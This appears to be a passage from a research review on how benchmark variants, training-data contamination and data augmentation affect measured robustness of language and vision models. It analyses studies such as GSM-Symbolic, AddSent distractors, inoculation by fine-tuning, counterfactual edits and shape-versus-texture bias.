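The filter uses three reference models that are not among the 14. At the strictest setting, it removes every variant that all three solved. But it doesn't filter the original problems the same way, which makes the comparison unfair. If rewriting a story made some problems harder and others easier, with no effect on average, keeping only the variants that some reference model failed would still produce a drop. The audit of the GSM-Symbolic distractors could have the opposite bias, since it may have removed the harder questions. The unfiltered figure of 2.3 points is the best guide to the effect of a new story, and the drop was statistically significant for 11 of the 14 models.

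Some of that drop may not be due to reasoning failures either. In one variant that models often get wrong, Priya spends $1,100 on fruit baskets at 25 cents and vegetable baskets at 100 cents, buys 4 fruit baskets and has 1% of her money left as change. The intended answer treats $11 of the $1,100 as change, which leaves enough for 1,088 vegetable baskets. But if Priya spent the full $1,100 on baskets, she bought 1,099 vegetable baskets. Other failures look more like real mistakes, such as reading $1,200 as $12.00 because the problem also mentions cents.

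The variants are meant to keep the original problem's answer, so a model that recalls that answer gets them right too. Singh and colleagues found signs of this in variants that contained production errors. One original problem mixes two fruit drinks, and the answer is 14 litres of water. A faulty variant changed the peach drink from four-sixths water to 60%, which makes the correct answer 13.4 litres, but Llama 4 Maverick still answered 14. A small drop in score on this benchmark therefore doesn't rule out memorisation.

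The newest results come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 easy questions, some with images, arranged in families of four close variants. The researchers chose starting questions that it would be surprising for a leading model to get wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and each got at least one correct answer in every family. When a family counted only if the model was consistently right, their average score fell to 85.8%. The highest score was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

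Occasional slips could produce most of that fall. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four answers right with probability 0.97⁴, or about 89%. If the errors instead came from a few families that the model could not solve at all, the family score would stay close to 97%. The leading models therefore seem able to solve all these problems, but not every time. Kelly and colleagues also found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the results are weaker evidence about reasoning from text.

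### Near-duplicates in training data

A model's score can also rise because its training data contains problems much like those in the test. Developers usually look for such overlap by searching for shared strings of words, which misses equivalent problems that are worded differently. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) instead searched by meaning through all of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pre-training data of Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They found at least one training example with equivalent content for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a benchmark drawn from the competition website CodeForces. These duplicates may well be unintentional, since many people independently write exercises on tasks such as flattening a nested list.

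To measure the effect on scores, the researchers made altered copies of the problems in half of a benchmark and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on them, using worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. This is data augmentation applied to the test itself. They then tested the model on both halves and on a second benchmark they considered related.

| Benchmark | Before | Half with copies in training | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
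|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3% → 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic (logic grids), paraphrased | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 22 points on problems that had no copies in the training data, so it can't have been recalling their answers. Yet it made almost no progress on TrueDetective, a benchmark of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the gain extends to new problems from the same benchmark but usually no further. The term doesn't explain what caused the gain. The model may have learned a shortcut that works on MuSR's stories, or a sound procedure that suits only stories built like them.

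MBPP is an exception. Fine-tuning on altered copies of its problems raised the score on HumanEval, another set of programming problems, by almost 12 points, whereas fine-tuning on exact copies lowered it by 6. The researchers suggest that the altered copies were varied enough that the model had to generalise to some extent. ZebraLogic is a weaker test of this idea, because paraphrased copies hardly helped on ZebraLogic itself and the supposedly related benchmark, ARC Challenge, consists of school science questions. When the researchers combined shuffling, substitution and paraphrasing on the ZebraLogic puzzles, the score fell to 28%, so altered copies can also lower scores.

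Far fewer copies can raise a score. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. At that rate, duplicates of 125 problems, half of MuSR, would make up 5% of the training data. They replaced 500 examples in a set of 10,000 with altered copies of those problems and fine-tuned the base version of Olmo 3 on the result. Compared with a model trained on clean data, it scored 16.9 points higher on the problems that had copies and 11.4 points higher on the others. Two Qwen models showed similar gains.

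These results make it harder to compare models of different ages. GSM-Symbolic's questions have been public since 2024, and developers now produce altered copies of maths problems in bulk. If a newer model has a smaller gap between its scores on original and altered questions, the scores alone can't show whether it reasons better or has trained on more questions of that type.

### Training on the test itself

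Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, used a direct method to find out how much a test depends on its questions being new. Benchmarks often come in two parts, a training split for developers to train on and a test split that they should keep aside. The researchers trained one model on each part by reinforcement learning, then gave both the test. They call the model trained on the test questions the oracle, and define the Oracle Performance Gap as:

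OPG = (*P*_test − *P*_train) / *P*_test

*P*_test is the oracle's accuracy on the test and *P*_train is the other model's. A large OPG means that training on the exact questions brings a big advantage. The OPG turned out to be close to zero for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on all four benchmarks in the main experiment, three of which appear here:

| Benchmark and model size | Before training | Trained on training split | Trained on test split | OPG |
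|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths), 3B | 62.2% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| MATH, 7B | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.1% |
| GSM8K, 7B | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.2% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams), 7B | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the two splits are so alike that success on unseen questions no longer shows much about generalisation. The HeadQA results support this conclusion. The 7B model gained 23 points from training on either split, and most of that gain came from 10% of the training split. The model probably learned little medicine from so few questions, and it seems more likely that it learned how to handle questions of this type.

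A small OPG on MATH may reflect the limits of the training method as much as how similar the training and test splits are. The 3B model gained only 2.4 points from training on the test questions themselves, which suggests that this training is not very good at teaching a model particular questions. The model tries each question five times per pass, and if all five answers are wrong, the training has nothing to reinforce. An oracle trained this way therefore learns little about the questions it can't already solve.

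Supervised fine-tuning, which does show the model the answers, gave much larger gaps. The 7B model scored 64.2% on MATH after fine-tuning on the test split and 42.0% after fine-tuning on the training split with worked solutions. But both scores are below the 68.8% it had before fine-tuning, so the comparison is between two models that fine-tuning made worse.

To test how far the gains from reinforcement learning extend, the researchers also trained models on 2,000 problems with similar content and tested them on five sets of increasingly different problems. The 7B model gained 7.25 points on the most similar set and lost 2.5 points on the least similar one. Each set had only 80 problems, so the loss is about two problems. The steady decline in gains across the five sets is more convincing, and the 3B model showed it too.

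In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced a rule of mathematics with a false one and asked models to follow it, such as doing addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. The 7B model trained on MATH scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones. It still applied the false rule correctly in about two problems out of five, so Chen and colleagues go too far in treating the result as definitive evidence that the model recites what it knows instead of reasoning. They report no score for the model before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether that training made the model better or worse at following a new rule.

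### What a small gap rules out

The robustness gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on original questions and its accuracy on altered ones, so it can shrink because the model gets worse at the original questions. Suppose training lowers accuracy on original questions from 90% to 80% and raises accuracy on altered ones from 70% to 75%. The gap falls from 20 points to 5, but 10 of those 15 points come from the loss on original questions. A model that gets almost every question wrong also has a small gap.

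When accuracy is high on both kinds of question, a small gap is evidence about strategy because it rules out procedures that would have failed. A model that correctly answers 97% of problems like the one about Liz's plums can't be using the doubling rule on more than a few of them, but it could still be ignoring every number with a different unit.

The number of questions also limits the conclusion. If a model makes no mistakes on *n* independent questions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 117 questions, that is 2.6%, so a shortcut that fails on one problem in fifty could go unnoticed. Altered versions of the same few templates provide even less assurance because their errors tend to occur together.

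A small gap is least informative when the same method produced both the training copies and the test questions, because the test questions then closely resemble the training data even if no two problems are identical. The gain could be like the one on MuSR, which extended to every part of the benchmark but not to other detective puzzles.

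## Retraining older models and then changing the attack

Long before today's language models existed, researchers faced the problem of testing a model on the same kind of altered question it was trained on. Their simplest remedy was to train a model on one attack and test it on another. These early models were small and wrote out no reasoning. Each did a single task, such as choosing a phrase from a passage or sorting sentence pairs into three groups. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to current models, but researchers still use the experimental designs.

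### Distractors in reading passages

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) attacked models that answer questions from SQuAD. The dataset has 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a phrase in the paragraph. A model's F1 score, out of 100, gives partial credit when the phrase it picks overlaps with the correct one.

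Their main attack, AddSent, adds a sentence to the end of the paragraph that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. It has four steps:

1. A program changes the question's meaning by swapping in antonyms and similar names or numbers. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. It has a fixed list with one fake answer per type, and in this case the list gives "Central Park".
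3. The program combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. People correct the grammar and throw out any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

Several versions of the sentence usually remain, and AddSent uses the one that lowers the model's score the most. The average score of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely took 96.6% of their wrong answers from the added sentence. People's scores fell by only 3.4 points when the added sentence was chosen at random from the remaining versions.

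Jia and Liang then retrained one of the models, BiDAF, on the original data plus a distractor for each training example, generated with only the three automatic steps. They tested it on AddSent and on a variant, AddSentMod, which puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, such as Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean for a person's name.

| BiDAF's training data | Score without distractors | Score on AddSent | Score on AddSentMod |
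|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 75.8 | 34.8 | 34.3 |
| With AddSent distractors | 75.1 | 70.4 | 39.2 |

AddSent lowered the ordinary model's score by 41 points, and retraining recovered almost 36 of them. On AddSentMod, retraining recovered only 5 of the about 41 points lost. The ordinary model scored about the same on both attacks, so AddSentMod is no harder in itself. Jia and Liang concluded that the retrained model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

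The test works because neither change should alter a careful reader's answer. If a model has learned to check whether a sentence answers the question, the position of the sentence shouldn't matter. But AddSentMod makes two changes at once, so the scores don't show how much each shortcut contributed.

### More varied distractors

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, separated the two changes and tried to remove both shortcuts. Their method, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random place in the paragraph and draws the fake answer at random from all the SQuAD training answers of the right type. They trained a stronger model related to BiDAF on data in which 20% of the examples had distractors.

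| Training data | No distractor | At the end (AddSent) | At the start | At a random place | At the start, new fake answers (AddSentMod) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

For the model trained with AddSent, moving the distractor to the start lowered the score by about 28 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5, so the main shortcut was the distractor's position. The model can't have ignored every last sentence, because some ordinary answers appear there and its score without distractors fell by less than a point. It may have learned a more selective rule, such as ignoring a last sentence that closely resembles the question.

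The model trained with AddSentDiverse did about equally well on all four attacks. It scored 2.6 points lower on AddSent than the model with the shortcut, so a developer who tested only on AddSent would have chosen the worse model.

Placing the training distractors at random worked, and so did always placing them in the middle of the paragraph. A model trained with middle placement scored 74.7 when the distractor came at the end and 74.3 when it came at the start, positions not used in its training. The middle may be harder to recognise than the ends, which would make a rule based on position harder to learn.

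All of these tests still use distractors that a program made by swapping words in the question. A rule that detects such swaps would pass them all, because training penalises a shortcut only on examples that the recipe can produce (see the section on theory). The results show that the model no longer depended on position or a short list of names, but they are weaker evidence that it could handle a distractor written in some other way.

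Wang and Bansal also gave the model extra inputs that marked synonyms and antonyms shared between question and passage. They argue that these inputs help only when the training data also includes varied distractors, because ordinary training gives the model no reason to use them. Their results only partly support this. On passages without distractors, the inputs raised the score of the model trained with AddSentDiverse by a point and did not raise the score of the ordinarily trained model, but on AddSent both models gained about 2 points.

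### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model can fail an attack because its training data contained nothing similar or because it is unable to learn the skill. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these cases apart. They took a trained model, fine-tuned it on a small dose of altered examples (1,000 at most), and tested it again on fresh examples of both kinds. They distinguish three outcomes:

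| Original examples | Altered examples | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high | Accuracy rises to nearly the same level | The original training data had a blind spot |
| No change | No change | The model has a weakness that more data of this kind does not fix |
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy may rise or not | The altered examples conflict with the original data, for instance because they have a different mix of labels |

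Most of their tests used natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The results below are for ESIM, one of their two inference models, except the last row, which is for BiDAF.

| Alteration | Gap on altered examples | Accuracy on original examples |
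|---|---|---|
| "and true is true" after the hypothesis | Over 90% closed with 100 examples | Stayed high |
| "and false is not true" after the hypothesis | Over 90% closed with 100 examples | Stayed high |
| Misspelled words | Mostly remained | Unchanged |
| "and true is true" five times after the premise | Mostly remained, but was only 2.5 points to begin with | Unchanged |
| Questions about quantities | Closed completely with 100 examples | Fell substantially |
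| Distractor at the end of a SQuAD passage | Over 60% closed with 400 examples | Fell by 7% |

The result for quantities looks as if the model learned arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found a better explanation in the data, where three rules are enough to label 82% of the 7,596 examples correctly:

- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
- If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral".
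- If only the premise contains one, answer "follows".

Guessing would get a third of the labels right. None of the rules requires reading a number, so a model could close most of the gap without comparing quantities. The rules don't hold for ordinary examples, so the fall in accuracy on those examples was a warning sign that the model might be using them.

A closed gap can be misleading even when accuracy on the original examples stays high. The phrase "and true is true" is meant to expose models that judge a hypothesis by how many words it shares with the premise, but every altered example contains it. After training on 100 of them, a model could learn to ignore those four words and still rely on shared words everywhere else. It would get the same score as a model that had stopped relying on shared words, so the result that Liu and colleagues interpret as a fixed blind spot could also mean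 that the model learned a new shortcut.

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, raised this objection and combined inoculation with a changed test. They used templates to generate hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs about quantities. For example, the statement that a marriage lasted more than 7 years implies that it lasted more than 2, contradicts that it lasted less than 5, and leaves open whether it lasted 8. They fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer trained on large amounts of text, on one range of numbers and tested it on another. The skill did not transfer to the new range, which a test on the training range alone could have missed. BERT had similar trouble with grammar. It needed a wide variety of complicated sentences in training to recognise that "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him" mean the same when they appear within long, complicated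 sentences.

A fall in accuracy on the original examples is ambiguous too. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) studied RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on statements about tables of facts. They trained it further on 100 edited statements. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 57.9% on test statements edited so that the correct label flipped, but fell from 74.9% to 67.4% on the main original test. They suspect that the model had relied on quirks of the original data that the edited data lacked.

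A simpler explanation for much of that fall is the mix of labels. The researchers did not edit neutral statements, so the inoculation data contained none, but the original test contained many. On a sample of original statements without neutral ones, accuracy fell only from 68.9% to 68.1%. The model had probably become less likely to answer "neutral", which reveals little about how it read the tables. Gupta and colleagues also inoculated the model with edited tables. Accuracy then fell by 6 points even without the neutral statements, so the mix of labels can't explain every loss.

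Inoculation is still used as a diagnostic. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) proposes it for studying triggers, short strings of words that make a model fail on many inputs.

### Counterfactual edits and the equal-data control

The film reviews described in the section on theory, which people had edited to reverse the opinion, come from *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019). A simple linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews got 80.0% of original test reviews right but only 51.0% of edited ones, about the same as guessing. When its training data also included the edited versions, it scored 83.7% on original reviews and 87.3% on edited ones.

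Adding the edited reviews doubled the amount of training data, which could raise accuracy by itself. An equal-data control tests this by comparing the mixed data with the same number of original reviews. When trained on 3,400 original reviews, the classifier scored 85.1% on original reviews and 54.3% on edited ones. So the amount of data doesn't explain the gain on edited reviews, and the edits slightly lowered accuracy on original ones.

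However, the test reviews were edited in the same way as the training reviews, so they don't test a kind of change the models hadn't trained on. Reviews and posts from other sources are a better test. BERT trained on the mixed data beat BERT trained on equally many original reviews by 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 3.6 on Twitter posts and 4.1 on Yelp reviews. Across five types of model and these three sources, models trained on the mixed data did better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

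Kaushik and colleagues also had people edit sentence pairs for natural language inference. The resulting training set had 8,300 pairs, including about 1,700 originals. BERT trained on this set scored 64.6% on pairs with an edited premise, compared with 44.6% for BERT trained on 8,300 unedited pairs. It did worse on unedited pairs, scoring 73.5% compared with 77.8%.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, used RoBERTa to repeat the equal-data comparison for these sentence pairs and added a test on sentences from ten other sources. The mixture of original and edited pairs beat the 1,700 original pairs alone but was no better than 8,300 unedited pairs. One likely reason is that an edited pair repeats most of the wording of its original. The mixture contained about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences,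 compared with 60,200 in the unedited data.

On hypotheses ending in "and false is not true", the model trained on the mixture did worse than even the one trained on only the 1,700 original pairs. Adding the edits hurt performance here, although it made the training set almost five times as large. Huang and colleagues see no clear reason to pay for edits as training data if writing a new example takes people about as long as editing an old one.

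The theory section described a proof by Joshi and He that, in a linear model, edits covering only some of the relevant features can be worse than no edits. They also tested the idea on RoBERTa, training each model on 700 original sentence pairs plus 700 edited pairs of one type. The baseline was trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. The columns below show accuracy (%) on different types of edit.

| Training data | Replace a word | Insert words | Replace a phrase | Change a number word | Change a negation | Delete words |
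|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs only | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| With replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| With inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| With replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on replaced words improved scores on replaced words but lowered them on every other type of edit. Training on inserted words lowered scores on negations by 14 points compared with training on no edits. These results are what one would expect if narrow edits teach a model to neglect the features that the editors did not change. Replacing whole phrases, a broader type of edit, did less harm.

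The effect does not always occur. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, adding training examples with replaced words improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested, including a rise from 61.0% to 70.8% for changed number words.

Joshi and He also found that using more types of edit raised accuracy on sentences from other sources, even when the training set stayed at 1,400 pairs. Beyond about 2,000 examples, edited data was no better than unedited data. On sentences from other sources, BERT scored 60.2% with edits and 59.7% without, while RoBERTa, a better model, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without. This difference between models may partly explain why Kaushik and colleagues found gains with older models and Huang and colleagues found none with RoBERTa, although the two groups also tested different tasks.

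Joshi and He found that the editors also strengthened a shortcut already in the data, the association between negation and contradiction. In ordinary sentence pairs, a hypothesis containing "not" or "no" usually contradicts the premise. On test examples with a negation but no contradiction, models trained with the edits scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for the baseline. This supports a suspicion Huang and colleagues had about their own result on negation.

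### Texture, shape and conflicting cues

Changing the attack can show that a model relies on the wrong thing, but may not show what that thing is. A conflicting-cue test is more specific, because each candidate rule gives a different answer to the same input. In the best-known example, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested image recognition with 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape ("cat") or the texture ("elephant"), people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network trained on the photo collection ImageNet, chose it 22% of the time.

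The researchers then repainted every training photo in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This kept the shapes but made texture a poor guide to the category. When they trained the same type of network on the repainted photos, its answer matched the shape 81% of the time.

This result is more convincing because the researchers repainted the training photos with a different technique from the one that produced the test images, so the network could not have just learned to undo one technique. They also checked that repainting had removed the shortcut by testing a network that could only examine patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show an object's overall shape. Its top five guesses included the right category for 70% of ordinary photos but only 10% of repainted ones.

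Training on repainted photos also helped the network handle damage it had not seen in training, such as noise, fog and poor compression. Training on both original and repainted photos lowered the average error score across 15 types of damage from 76.7 to 69.3. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this to the network's use of shape, since noise easily disrupts a texture but usually leaves an outline visible. If they are right, augmentation made the network more robust by changing its strategy.

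Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, doubted the second step, that using shape makes a network robust. If it does, other ways of teaching a network to use shape should also make it robust. They trained a smaller network on line drawings that a program had extracted from photos of 20 categories, and compared it with networks trained on repainted photos and on several combinations. They also trained every network on ordinary photos at some stage.

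| Training images | Shape choices out of 100 | Texture choices out of 100 | Accuracy on damaged photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photos | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Line drawings | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted line drawings | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Repainted line drawings blended with photos | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on line drawings quadrupled the number of times the network chose shape but left it slightly worse on damaged photos than a network trained only on ordinary photos. The most robust network chose shape less often than the others trained on altered images. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that robustness came from the variety of styles and that the greater use of shape was a by-product. Their results show that a network can change its strategy and become more robust without the change in strategy causing the robustness, though they don't rule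 out that shape helps in some cases.

A further experiment suggests that the networks did not need to learn new features. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photos and froze everything except the numbers that scale and shift the signals between its layers. Tuning these numbers on repainted photos raised the network's shape choices from 63 to 130 out of 400. Tuning them on blurred photos raised its accuracy on such photos from 43% to 77%. The frozen part must already have contained information about shape, and features that survive blur, but they had little influence on the network's choices. So a large shift in a conflicting-cue test can come from reweighting existing features.

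In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also dispute what the original test measures. They point out that the test's images spread the texture across the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage. The textures also contain fragments of shape, and the people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines.

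Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its normal accuracy when they smoothed away texture. When they cut each photo into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which leaves small shapes intact, it kept 83%. With a 6-by-6 grid, which destroys even small shapes, it kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape rather than texture.

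Their method also has a weakness. A network may fail on shuffled photos because they look unlike its training data, not because it needs the missing cue. Geirhos and colleagues had designed the conflicting-cue images to avoid that problem. The flaws that Burgert and colleagues identify also don't explain the rise from 22% to 81%, because both networks were tested on the same images. Training on repainted photos did change which cue the network followed, even if "texture" is the wrong name for the earlier cue.

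## Supervised fine-tuning of language models on altered maths problems

The older models in the previous section were trained only on the correct label or phrase. Language models fine-tuned on maths problems are usually also trained on worked solutions, and supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in those solutions. Training on altered problems can therefore change how a model writes its solutions as well as which answers it reaches, and the two effects are easy to confuse.

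### Problems with irrelevant numbers

In 2024, Anantheswaran and colleagues fine-tuned five models on ordinary word problems, on versions with irrelevant quantities added by a language model, or on both. The table shows accuracy (%) on the simpler test problems with irrelevant quantities.

| Model | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on altered problems | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 42.6 | 50.8 | 44.0 |
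| Mistral 7B | 36.1 | 50.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama-2 13B | 62.3 | 60.7 | 63.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 80.4 | 83.9 | 83.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 84.3 | 88.9 | 85.9 |

The reported gain of about 8% is an average over the two Llama models and Mistral, although the scores in the table give an average gain of about 7 points. The test set has only about 60 problems, so a gain of 8 points means solving about five more problems.

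The researchers wrote the 60 test problems by hand instead of generating them with the training recipe. But in 40 of them, the added quantity is of a kind that has nothing to do with the question, such as the acidity of some sweets when the question asks for the number of boxes. The training recipe, which required a new unit for every added quantity, produces the same kind of distractor. In 12 harder problems, the quantity matters in principle but its value doesn't change the answer. Anantheswaran and colleagues report one score for the whole set, so the gain could come entirely from problems with the familiar kind of distractor.

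Training on both sets, which is data augmentation in the strict sense, raised accuracy by only about 2 points on average. For the models trained on altered problems alone, scores on ordinary problems changed by less than 4 points in either direction. Those scores would have fallen sharply if the models had learned to discard a number every time.

The form of the solutions may also explain why mixing the two training sets gave only a small gain. GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and for the altered problems it identified the irrelevant quantities before calculating. The two sets therefore differed in the form of their solutions as well as in their problems, and a model trained on both forms may often fall back on the ordinary one.

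*DAGGER* (2026) shows that the form of the solution can matter by itself. Its models learned to write each solution as a graph of calculations, with a separate kind of node for distractors. Few of the training problems contained distractors, and none were added, yet the models became more robust on tests with many of them. A model that has to label every quantity before calculating may be less likely to use an irrelevant one.

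### From one maths benchmark to another

In *MuggleMath*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested how far the gains from augmentation extend. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite each GSM8K training problem in five ways: changing the numbers, introducing fractions or percentages, combining concepts, adding a condition and making the problem more complex. GPT-4 wrote most of the solutions. The table shows the accuracy (%) of Llama-2 7B after fine-tuning on the original problems and after fine-tuning on the augmented data.

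| Test | Original GSM8K | Augmented data |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.6 | 69.8 |
| GSM8K with new numbers | 30.1 | 62.8 |
| GSM8K rewritten in the five ways | 17.2 | 44.3 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 31.9 | 70.9 |
| MAWPS (short word problems) | 60.0 | 89.8 |
| TabMWP (problems with tables) | 27.8 | 35.6 |

The accuracy gap between original and number-swapped problems shrank from about 11.5 points to 7, while accuracy on both rose a lot. The training data included number swaps, so this is not a held-out test. Li and colleagues think the problems in SVAMP and MAWPS, two separate benchmarks, are too similar to GSM8K's to count as a different domain.

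Training on altered GSM8K problems did not, however, improve Llama-2 7B's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The model scored 6.0% on MATH after training first on the original GSM8K and then on MATH, and it scored the same when the largest augmented version of GSM8K replaced the original. Adding 300,000 altered problems to the MATH training data raised the MATH score from 6.5% to 23.1%, but the GSM8K score only from 42.5% to 45.4%. A tenth as many altered GSM8K problems had raised the GSM8K score to about 58%.

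This lack of transfer is weak evidence that the model learned only a shortcut. As Li and colleagues point out, a pupil who studies a lot of elementary arithmetic still can't do high-school mathematics. Similarly, a model could have learned a sound procedure for word problems and still lack the algebra or geometry that MATH requires. The small gain on grade-school problems from training on MATH is harder to explain, since those problems need no advanced knowledge. They do require careful reading of a story, though, and training on MATH gives less practice at that.

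Two other results suggest that the altered problems worked largely as extra practice on the same kind of question. Doubling the number of problems by augmentation raised Llama-2 7B's GSM8K score by about 6.8 points, close to the 6.6 points earlier researchers had estimated for doubling the human-written problems. Further training on 20,500 solutions whose final answers were probably all wrong still raised the GSM8K-trained model's score to 46.1%, compared with 58.7% for the same number of correct solutions. A solution with a wrong answer can still contain many correct steps, but part of the gain may come from learning how to lay out a solution.

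### Programs that separate method from arithmetic

When a model reasons in words, a wrong answer may come from a wrong method or from a slip in the arithmetic. In program-of-thought prompting, the model instead writes a short program, and a computer runs it to get the answer. For the original pear problem the program could be:

`nina = 6; omar = nina + 3; print(nina + omar)`

If the numbers change to 8 and 5, a model that understands the problem should write the same program with those values. The computer does the arithmetic, so a wrong answer must come from the program. The program is still not a complete record of the method. The doubling rule from the first section, `print(2 * 6 + 3)`, also gives the right answer with any numbers, so changing them would never expose the rule.

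Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, used this method to test whether fine-tuning makes a model treat equivalent problems alike. Their test had 1,121 GSM8K problems and 6,701 altered versions, about six per problem, with new numbers but the same underlying calculation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on GSM8K in two ways:

- The concrete training set pairs the original problems with correct programs.
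- The masked training set replaces names and numbers with typed variables, such as `alice_books:int` for a whole number of books.

Neither training set contains copies of a problem with different numbers, so number swaps are a better test of whether the model's strategy changed than the kinds of alterations used in training. But this experiment can't show what training on number-swapped copies would do.

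Zhou and colleagues count a "new error" when a model solves the original problem but fails at least one altered version, and a "recovered error" when it fails the original but solves at least one altered version. These are the results for Llama-3.1 8B:

| Measure | Before training | Masked | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original GSM8K problems | 83.6% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy on altered versions | 69.2% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
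| Robustness gap | 14.4 points | 13.7 points | 13.7 points |
| New errors | 431 | 212 | 213 |
| Recovered errors | 167 | 87 | 87 |

Both kinds of inconsistency fell by about half, but the gap barely changed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model became more consistent but not more correct, and that models "learn to fail the same way".

The masked and concrete sets gave almost identical results, so hiding the numbers brought no extra benefit. Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025) report a similar difficulty with a related method in *AbstRaL*. The model reads a problem with symbols in place of its numbers and writes a symbolic solution for a tool to evaluate, but after supervised fine-tuning alone, the solution often didn't match the problem. They argue that this training makes a model learn the story around each example along with the abstract calculation. They got better results when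 they added reinforcement learning.

### Do models learn to fail the same way?

Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on original problems and by 5.4 points on altered ones, so the figures do not support the claim that correctness stayed the same. The gap between the two scores barely changed.

The error counts also show what kind of consistency increased. Zhou and colleagues give a second set of counts under a stricter definition, in which a model must fail every altered version. Combining the two sets sorts the 1,121 problems by how Llama-3.1 8B did on their altered versions:

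| Altered versions of a problem | Before training | After masked training |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 553 | 794 |
| Some right, some wrong | 531 | 256 |
| All wrong | 37 | 71 |

The number of problems with mixed results fell by 275. On net, "all right" gained 241 problems and "all wrong" gained 34, so most of the increase in consistency came from problems being answered correctly every time. The proportions for Mistral are similar, with net gains of 166 and 35.

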